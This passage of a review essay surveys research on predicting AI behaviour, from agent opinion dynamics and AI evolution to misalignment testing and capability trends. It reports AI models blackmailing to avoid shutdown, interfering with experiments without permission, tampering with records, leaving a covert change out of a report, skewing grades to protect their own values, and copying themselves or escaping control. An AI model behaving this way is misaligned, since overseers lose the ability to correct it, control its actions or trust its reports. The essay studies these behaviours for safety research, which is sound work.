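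In physics, the amount of randomness is called temperature, and the point at which firm majorities stop forming is the critical temperature. El and colleagues found that all four models were below it on both types of question. The groups also tended toward agreement rather than splitting into two hostile camps, because agents followed their friendly connections much more than they resisted the unfriendly ones. The fitted weight of a friendly connection was between 0.99 and 3.03. The weight of an unfriendly one was never above 0.73 and was clearly negative in only one case, which means agents mostly ignored their opponents or even followed them a little.

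Whether agreement is good depends on the question. In mathematics, with all four models, groups went from a wrong majority to a correct one more often than the reverse, and the fitted weights suggest agents with the correct answer were more persuasive. On the political statements, with three of the four models, groups drifted toward the political right. The tendency to agree doesn't explain the direction of that drift, which presumably comes from the models' training or the choice of statements.

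The four models are small or fairly old, so El and colleagues also tried a community of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6-sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Their rule scored 80–82% when predicting one round ahead. Over eight rounds of mathematics, it scored 67%, below the 71% scored by a simpler rule in which every agent follows the group's average opinion, so knowing who talked to whom didn't improve the longer forecast. That test used a single network and one run per question. In all the communities, the agents faced one yes-or-no question at a time, couldn't choose whom to talk to and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Agents in a real company wouldn't have these limits, and whether such a simple rule would still work is an open question.

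### Breeders and ecosystems

The researchers set the rules in both experiments. In a real economy, buyers, developers and governments influence which AI systems spread, and Hendrycks's critics think this changes what we should expect.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's three conditions. But so does the breeding of farm animals, and breeders often favor docile ones. They treat Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their traits from one or two parents, with small random changes. AI engineers, by contrast, borrow ideas from rival systems, make large redesigns and try changes they expect to work. The more that intelligent planning directs the process, the less reason there is to expect the selfishness that blind competition produces. Boudry and Friederich agree with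 Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be very dangerous.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) makes a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises by itself in an open environment. Tierra, a simulated world where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, is an example of an ecosystem scenario. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them. Müller and Szathmáry, who are biologists, and Steels, an AI researcher, think current AI is getting closer to an ecosystem.

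Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, doubts this. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. Boudry points out that people still choose the coding tests that decide which agents get to have offspring. (A version of the essay appeared in May as Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).)

The two sides also disagree about whether domestication keeps working as AIs become more capable. Breeders select animals for traits such as milk or fur, which have little effect on people's ability to control the animals. Developers select AIs for intelligence, which may help the AIs escape control, according to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry answers that chess engines have become vastly better than people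 without becoming any harder to control. That is true, but chess engines can only choose moves, so they are weak evidence about AIs that can write code and use the internet.

Müller and colleagues also objected that many people now copy and modify AIs, so the result looks more like an ecology than a farm. A company may select for docility, and a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps users scrolling. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, with many breeders. Thousands of dog owners with different tastes produced many kinds of dog, and he thinks many kinds of buyer make it less likely that all AIs will become selfish. He compares AIs that people select for harmful purposes to cigarettes, which their makers designed to be addictive.

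He is right that this isn't blind selection, but human selection doesn't always produce what the breeders want. People bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, a person set the charge for tokens in the arithmetic market, and the result was wrong answers that nobody wanted. Human selection is therefore a reason to doubt that AIs will evolve a general drive for power, but not a reason to expect good results.

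### Deception and testing

In July, PNAS published a short version of Boudry's objections along with *Reply to Boudry* by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). They argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because developers of complex AIs can test only what a system does and may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Simple arithmetic supports them. An AI that fails badly once in 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses.

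Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* answers that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by appearance and behavior without knowing any genetics. But a breeder who misjudged a dog could usually correct the mistake in the next litter. Developers may not get that chance with an AI that can do great damage.

Boudry also thinks it is misleading to say that current language models deceive. A moth with false eyes on its wings deceives birds in a biological sense, because its genes spread if the trick works. A language model has no such stake in being believed, and developers retrain models caught deceiving people. But a trait can spread even if the individual has no stake in it. The agents in the arithmetic market could not know of any gain from silence, yet prompts for silence spread. If users or graders prefer an AI that flatters them, developers may keep more of whatever causes the flattery.

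Retraining has a mixed effect. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate systems are deceptive, and a test catches nine of them and wrongly rejects none of the others. Deceptive systems fall from 10% of the total to about 1%, as Boudry would expect. But the test can't detect the one that remains. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research makes the same point about attempts to stop AIs from reproducing. Imperfect controls select for the ability to escape them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

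### If AIs reproduce on their own

Both sides want to ban the release of AIs that copy themselves without supervision. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which current systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They concede that this isn't yet evolution. A single escape doesn't require selection, and selection would shape the escaped AIs only if they kept reproducing with variations that their copies inherit.

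Boudry thinks such an escape is likely at some point, but he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AIs could help to hunt down the others. The comparison with parasites is only partly reassuring, because a parasite often needs a living host, whereas an AI with its own electricity and computers might not need people and could compete with them for resources. Boudry notes that humans drove many large animals to extinction, though those animals had no tame humans to help them. One of his readers adds that feral dogs still resemble domestic dogs more than wolves, so escaped AIs might keep much of the docility that people had selected for. That seems plausible for the first generations, but less so after thousands.

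Müller and colleagues argue that when some experts think society could collapse, governments should plan for the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion. Boudry answers that caution can also do harm, as when several countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots that the disease caused far more often. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but point out that regulators can't apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing both a model and the whole system around it for the ability to evolve.

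### What buyers can check

In ordinary markets, people still decide which AIs to keep, and what they select for depends on what they can observe. A customer who checked the arithmetic would soon stop paying for answers that are wrong 90% of the time. Pilgrim and colleagues accept this, but note that in many fields people can't or don't check the work.

Their figures give a rough estimate of how much checking would be enough to favor accurate agents. Suppose agents pay for tokens and also pay the fine of 500 for each wrong answer that a customer notices, and let $q$ be the share of errors noticed. The average cost per answer is then $443 + 30q$ for accurate agents like those that evolved under fines, and $160 + 450q$ for the silent ones. The accurate agents are cheaper only if $q$ is above about 67%. This comparison leaves out agents in between, which might do better than either. If a law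 raised the fine to 1,200, the accurate agents would be cheaper even if customers noticed only 30% of the errors.

Other experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues describe are consistent with this. Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions as they went. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Vallinder and Hughes had agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another, and the more successful half survived each generation. Cooperation increased over ten generations among agents using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those using GPT-4o. So even someone who knows exactly what a market rewards may predict the wrong direction of change if they don't know which model the agents use.

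## Language models whose errors are measured for consistency

Arguments about a misaligned superintelligence usually assume that it would pursue the wrong goal consistently. An agent's goal helps predict the result of its actions only if the agent keeps pursuing that goal. An AI that failed in a different way each time it ran could still do harm, but nobody could predict the harm from its goal.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common in current language models. They gave models the same tasks many times and checked whether the errors repeated. (The work came out of a fellowship program at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.)

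### Bias and variance

A bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high has bias. One that gives a different reading every time you step on it has variance. Statisticians split the average squared error into these two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely single answers scatter around their average. Statisticians usually apply the formula to a model that they retrain many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and varied only the random choice of words in its answers and, for some tasks, the example questions in its prompt. They then defined error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance:

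$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and the errors before dividing.

Take a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write answer A as (1, 0, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and use the squared distance between answers as the error. If a model always answers B, its average answer is B, so the squared bias is 1 + 1 = 2 and the variance is 0. Its error-incoherence is 0. If a model picks at random, its average answer is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), and the squared bias is

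$$\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^2 = 0.75.$$

Each answer is also at a squared distance of 0.75 from that average, so the variance is 0.75 too, and the error-incoherence is 0.5.

| How the model answers | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C or D at random | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A, B, C or D at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
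| A 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| A 90% of the time, otherwise B, C or D at random | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the measure. One model makes the same mistake whenever it errs, and the other makes all three mistakes equally often, but their scores are almost the same. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence equals its accuracy. So a model that behaves well 99% of the time and does one particular harmful thing the other 1% scores 0.99, close to the maximum.

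The score also depends on how we group the answers. The model that picks B, C or D at random scores 0.33, but if we group those three answers together as "wrong", it gives the same answer every time and scores 0. Likewise, if an agent sabotages every project by a different method, its behavior is inconsistent when we classify it by method but perfectly consistent when we classify it only by whether it is sabotage.

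### What the study found

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science or general knowledge, 500 real programming problems, and questions about how the model would act in situations relevant to AI safety, such as being disconnected. For the programming problems, the researchers recorded which automated checks each attempt passed. They usually collected at least 30 answers per question. Their main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic measure of error instead of squared distance, but the two gave similar patterns.

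Their most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises with the length of a model's reasoning. This held in every setting when they sorted the questions by how much a model wrote before answering. Because models write more about harder questions, the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts had substantially higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although the two halves were similarly accurate.

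The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on general-knowledge questions of every difficulty. Their errors on the easy questions were also more consistent than those of smaller models, but their errors on the hardest questions were about as inconsistent or slightly more so, and this trend was noisy. The Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, but the Llama 3 models didn't.

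In a toy experiment, Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias, or consistent error, fell much faster with size than their variance, or inconsistent error.

Combining several attempts makes errors more consistent. Averaging $E$ independent answers divides the variance by $E$ but leaves the bias unchanged, so the average answer is no closer to the right one. For the random guesser in the table, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.75 to 0.075 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 9%. Averaging is no longer possible once an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as permanently deleting a file.

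Hägele and colleagues infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. Their blog post gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They make an exception for goals that developers reward by mistake, where they worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve. Their tasks had clear right answers, so there was little room for that kind of mistake.

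### Objections to the study

Error-incoherence can rise while a model gets better. Suppose the squared bias falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and the variance falls from 0.10 to 0.04. The total error falls to a quarter of what it was, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 80%. RobertM, a writer on the forum LessWrong, makes this point in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, asking why anyone should be reassured by a model whose errors are tiny but mostly variance. RobertM also objects that a scheming AI could look friendly and "incoherent" for as long as people were measuring it.

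These objections are correct, so a high score isn't a sign that a model can't pursue a goal. A commenter on the post gave another reason. In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy is to randomize, so a perfect player would make different moves in different rounds.

The tasks limit the conclusion too. Bias is the distance from a target, so researchers can calculate it only where they know the right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out open-ended goals and hidden objectives, which are mostly what worries people about misalignment. The work was also done in the summer of 2025, so the models are more than a year old. Several commenters pointed out that AI companies are working hard to keep their models on track over longer tasks, so we should expect this trait to change.

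*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests another explanation for the finding about longer reasoning. A short argument may be able to make only a few of the options look right, while a long one can do so for almost any of them. Longer attempts would then end in more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still help predict when a model's answers will vary, but it wouldn't show that long reasoning makes models erratic.

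Hägele and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect inconsistency. A language model is a dynamical system, which moves from state to state as it writes, and only a vanishingly small fraction of possible dynamical systems optimize a fixed goal. This counting argument has the same flaw as the ones for AI doom. In a reply included in RobertM's post, Claude Opus 4.5 notes that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training finds them easily.

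Another commenter gave the best defense of the study's relevance. If training tends to produce a very capable agent with the wrong goal, its failures should be consistent, as when the video-game agent kept going right instead of getting the coin. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that training doesn't tend to produce such agents. The commenter called this evidence "extremely weak", which seems fair, since the tasks were unlikely to reveal any goals the models had.

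A reply from the authors' side conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, which was closer to the consistency of errors across samples, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The current versions use the term "error-incoherence", and the blog post now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that even the narrower measure combines failures that have different causes and need different fixes.

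Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, but two studies of AI agents found something similar. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, evaluated 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, which includes consistency between runs. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same tasks across 11 families of models. On some tasks a model failed every time, typically by taking the same wrong approach. On others it sometimes succeeded and sometimes drifted gradually away from the sequence of steps shared by successful runs. Distinguishing these two kinds of failure takes more than one run.

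### Misbehavior that repeats

Researchers have also measured how often models take harmful actions. In 2025, Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they faced an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three such tests. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate near zero, and Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall misbehavior rate of 0% on the tests.

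Other tests still find misbehavior in newer models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, searched for scenarios in which current models misbehave and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one, a model working as a research agent has objected to an experiment that its managers have decided to run anyway. In another, a company founder asks for help that involves hiding a suspicious payment. For some of the models, the table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which the model interfered with the experiment without permission or tampered with the company's records.

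| Model | Interfered with the experiment | Tampered with records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 20 |

Some of this behavior is very consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of those it did so secretly. Its methods varied, and included editing configuration files, replacing data and rewriting code. Someone who had watched a few runs could have predicted that the next one would involve interference without being able to say what kind. (In 12 of the 20 runs the model wrote that it might be in a test, so nobody can be sure that it would act the same way in a real company.)

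These results also show that error-incoherence is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. If the right behavior is not to interfere, and we count only whether a model interferes, then its error-incoherence is the share of runs in which it doesn't interfere. This share was 5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 90% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the model with the most incoherent errors misbehaved least.

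A model can be inconsistent between runs and still be largely consistent within one. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that openly canceling the job would alert the team, so it made a change that was harder to notice and later left it out of its report. A model that did this in only one run out of 20 would have an error-incoherence of 95%, but it would still have carried out a plan with several steps in that run. In their reply, the Hot Mess researchers list consistency within a single transcript among the things they didn't measure.

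Four successive versions of Claude Opus interfered in 40%, 65%, 10% and 25% of runs. With only 20 runs per version, the 95% confidence interval is about 43–82% for Opus 4.6 and 3–30% for Opus 4.7, so the drop between them is too large to attribute to chance. The rise from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 could easily be chance. At least in this scenario, one version's rate would have been a poor forecast of the next version's.

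A model's rate in one scenario was also a poor predictor of its rate in the other. Grok 4.3 rarely interfered with the experiment and nearly always tampered with the records, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the reverse. Across the 12 models tested in both scenarios, the correlation between the two rates is about −0.14, close to zero. This makes sense if some models simply follow instructions, since obedience is right in the first scenario and wrong in the second. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these numbers, partly because they developed the scenarios by testing them on particular models.

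### Telling a goal from a mistake

A high rate of misbehavior doesn't show that a model is pursuing a goal, since it may just be making the same mistake repeatedly. As with the thermostat and the open window, changing the conditions can help tell the two apart. Lynch and colleagues did this with models that grade other models' work. They chose transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds and asked the graders whether the model had complied, so the correct grade was always "non-compliant".

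When told that developers would use transcripts with this grade to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong grade in 74% of 90 calls. When told that developers would instead train against whatever the graders marked "compliant", it gave the wrong grade in 3%. The transcripts and the correct grade were the same, so careless reading can't explain the difference. The grades changed with their stated consequences, as they would if the model were steering toward an outcome.

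This is better evidence that a model is consistently pursuing an unauthorized aim than a high rate alone would be, but it covers a narrow case. The researchers had picked transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. With the same wording that led Opus 4.8 to give the wrong grade in 74% of calls, four models from other developers did so in only 1–14%. Many people would also share the aim, which was to preserve a model's willingness to refuse unethical requests.

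Small changes to the test had large effects. With the original instructions, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade in 85.6% of calls. With a stricter definition of compliance, this fell to 6.7%, but largely because the model returned no valid grade in about three quarters of the calls, mostly because it refused to. For Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 50% to 74% when the researchers gave the model more room to reason, because the old limit had cut off some of its answers before the grade.

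### Forecasting from a sample

Developers want to use such measurements to predict what will happen when millions of people use a model. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for behaviors too rare to appear in testing. The same query can produce a harmless response almost every time and a harmful one occasionally, so they estimate the probability of a harmful response for each test query. They then look at how this probability grows among the most dangerous queries.

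Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$, the quantity $-\ln Q(n)$ roughly follows a power law, so that each tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies it by the same factor. Suppose that tests give $Q(100) = 10^{-6}$ and $Q(1{,}000) = 10^{-4}$. Then $-\ln Q$ has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, it reaches 4.1 at $n = 100{,}000$, and

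$$Q(100{,}000) \approx e^{-4.1} \approx 0.017.$$

The most dangerous query in 100,000 should therefore produce a harmful response about 1.7% of the time, although nobody has seen that query yet. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their underlying base models. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is imprecise, but much better than assuming that what didn't happen in testing won't happen later. Across all their settings, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

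Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a similar contrast between single queries and large sets of them. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but with 74% at least once in 10,000 tries. Rewording a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so the rate for one wording is a poor guide to the rate for another. Yet estimates for a whole set of queries accurately forecast the average and worst-case risk for queries outside the set.

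Both methods assume that later queries resemble the test queries, an assumption Jones and colleagues state explicitly. The comparison with floods is most useful here, because a hundred years of records won't help much after someone has built a dam upstream. Similarly, a forecast based on today's chat queries is of little use for predicting how the same model will behave with access to a company's email, and of even less use for predicting how its successor will behave.

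The same limit appears in attempts to predict a model's behavior from a single response. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained forecasters to read one response, including the reasoning, and estimate how likely the model was to give the same answer again. They ran each model ten times on each prompt to see how often its answers repeated, then trained a forecaster on that model's responses.

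For the small model Qwen3.5-2B, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual rates, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same responses without special training, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.27. So the responses contain information about consistency that isn't apparent from reading them as ordinary text.

That success didn't carry over well to new kinds of questions. For another small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, Levy and colleagues trained a forecaster on two sets of questions and tested it on a third. Depending on which set they left out, the correlation was 0.24, 0.12 or 0.005. A little extra training on the new set raised these figures to 0.54, 0.19 and 0.44. On a familiar task, such a forecaster could flag answers for a person to check, but it isn't yet a way to predict behavior in situations nobody has sampled.

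### How far alignment training carries over

Predicting behavior in new situations requires knowing how a model generalizes from its training. Kutasov and colleagues studied this with the 2025 tests, starting with Claude Sonnet 4, which had an average misbehavior rate of 22%. They first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations very similar to the tests, and the rate fell only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

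They then tried examples in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. In the tests, the AI itself faces the dilemma and has to act. These examples lowered the rate as much as the largest set of near-copies did, with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader set of automated safety audits. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

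Good behavior can carry over to quite different situations, which is evidence against the view that training teaches models only to pass the tests they have seen. But how far it carries over depends on how developers produced it. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies of a test could lower the rate of misbehavior on that test without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received such training, and Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't, both almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often in situations far from its training. A low rate on a test therefore doesn't by itself show how well a model will behave elsewhere.

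Tests that developers keep out of training are more informative for this reason, but Kutasov and colleagues don't treat even these as a guarantee. Their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, most of their experiments used small or medium-sized models, and they don't know whether the methods will keep working as models become more capable.

Earlier training also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values they were supposed to have, before the usual training in how to behave. Two models that then received identical training in behavior could end up with different values, depending on which documents had been used. Someone who saw only the later training, and tested the models only on situations like those in it, might have been unable to predict where they would differ.

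## Trend lines for AI capability and the forecasts drawn from them

In an essay for MIRI (2007), Yudkowsky complained that people were mixing up separate ideas about the future of AI. One is that technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when machines will become as intelligent as people. Another is that the future after that point is unknowable, because nobody can outguess a smarter mind. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) past that point to describe the year 2099 is making a forecast that the second idea rules out.

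Weaker versions of the two ideas are compatible. We might be able to predict from a curve when AI will reach some level of ability, but not what it will do then. However, Yudkowsky also described a third idea, that AI will speed up the research that produces better AI. Progress would then outpace the old curve, making forecasts from it unreliable when people most wanted them.

### Predicting a model's average error

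The smoothest curves in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its error, called the loss, is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to more than 400 models:

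$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of adjustable parameters in the model and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model was, since nobody can predict every word of a text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both numbers by ten takes about 100 times as much computing power and reduces the loss to 1.81. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the right token then rises from about 14% to 16%. (Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and a colleague refitted the data in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, so the decimals deserve little trust.)

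Nguyen (2026) explains in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that scaling laws have held over many orders of magnitude, so developers can estimate a model's final loss before the full training run. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power. The loss is easier to forecast because it averages an enormous number of separate predictions. Developers could forecast GPT-4's average error on the next token much better than they could forecast which tokens it would get wrong. Nguyen adds that no existing theory reliably predicts when a network will cope with unfamiliar inputs.

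### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

A small improvement in loss can come with a large change in what a model can do. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic gave the example of three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The loss fell smoothly across these models, and no one could tell from its curve when the model would learn to add.

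Later that year, Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities, meaning abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises steadily from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

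This explains many of the jumps, but they still matter, because someone who wants a correct sum has no use for a number with most of its digits right. The reply showed that a forecaster can sometimes predict a jump by tracking a finer measure of performance on the same task.

Later work supports a mixed view. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models some extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage the task without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The method is useful, but that range is much shorter than the ten-thousandfold increase in computing power covered by the forecast of GPT-4's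 loss, and the method works only for abilities that somebody has thought to test.

### Time horizons

Loss is also hard to relate to anything people do at work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures how long a task a model can complete. People with relevant expertise first do each task, and the time they take serves as the measure of its difficulty. A model then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

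$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $k$ determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. When $t = h$, the probability is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. This is the Elo formula from chess in another form, with the task in the place of the opponent.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Those two figures imply that $k$ is about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, a 99% success rate would correspond to tasks of about half a minute. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measuring such high reliability accurately would take many more tasks, so the half minute is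 only an illustration.

The horizon measures difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, since models usually finish much faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being even on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knew only the horizon would predict the result of any one task badly.

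*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth then sped up, and in August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to then. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably.

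In November 2026, METR released a suite with much longer tasks, along with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months.

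The tasks behind this trend are mostly software tasks with answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tried tasks that require judgment. METR staff asked models to design new tests for AI systems and found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models probably do worse on such tasks partly because developers have made much of their recent progress with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers and is harder to use when nobody can quickly say what the right answer is.

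### What a change of slope does to a forecast

If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, then after $T$ months it has grown by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. Modest differences in $d$ lead to very different forecasts because $d$ is in the exponent. The table starts from a horizon of one work week.

| Doubling time | Growth over 24 months | Horizon after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | 11 weeks |
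| 4 months | 64-fold | 64 weeks |
| 3.6 months | 102-fold | 102 weeks |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% less for each doubling | about 1,400-fold | about 1,400 weeks |

(In the last row, the doublings get shorter so quickly that the formula gives no answer beyond 36 months, so that pattern would have to end sooner.)

An error in the current horizon matters much less than an error in the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. One kind of systematic error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, that would shift a forecast by only about four months. The doubling time never changed by more than 10% in any version of the analysis, but a 10% change in either direction would put growth over two years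 anywhere from 67-fold to 170-fold.

It also isn't clear that each doubling is equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than those taking 2 minutes. Above half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This may have made some of the earlier growth easier than it looked, but it can't have done so since 2025, because the best models had already passed half an hour by then.

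Nobody has a theory that predicts the doubling time. The trend is probably smooth partly because it averages separate improvements from many research groups, and partly because companies spend more when they fall behind their competitors. Both effects depend on continued investment. If investors lost confidence in AI, every group would have less money at the same time, and their improvements would no longer be independent.

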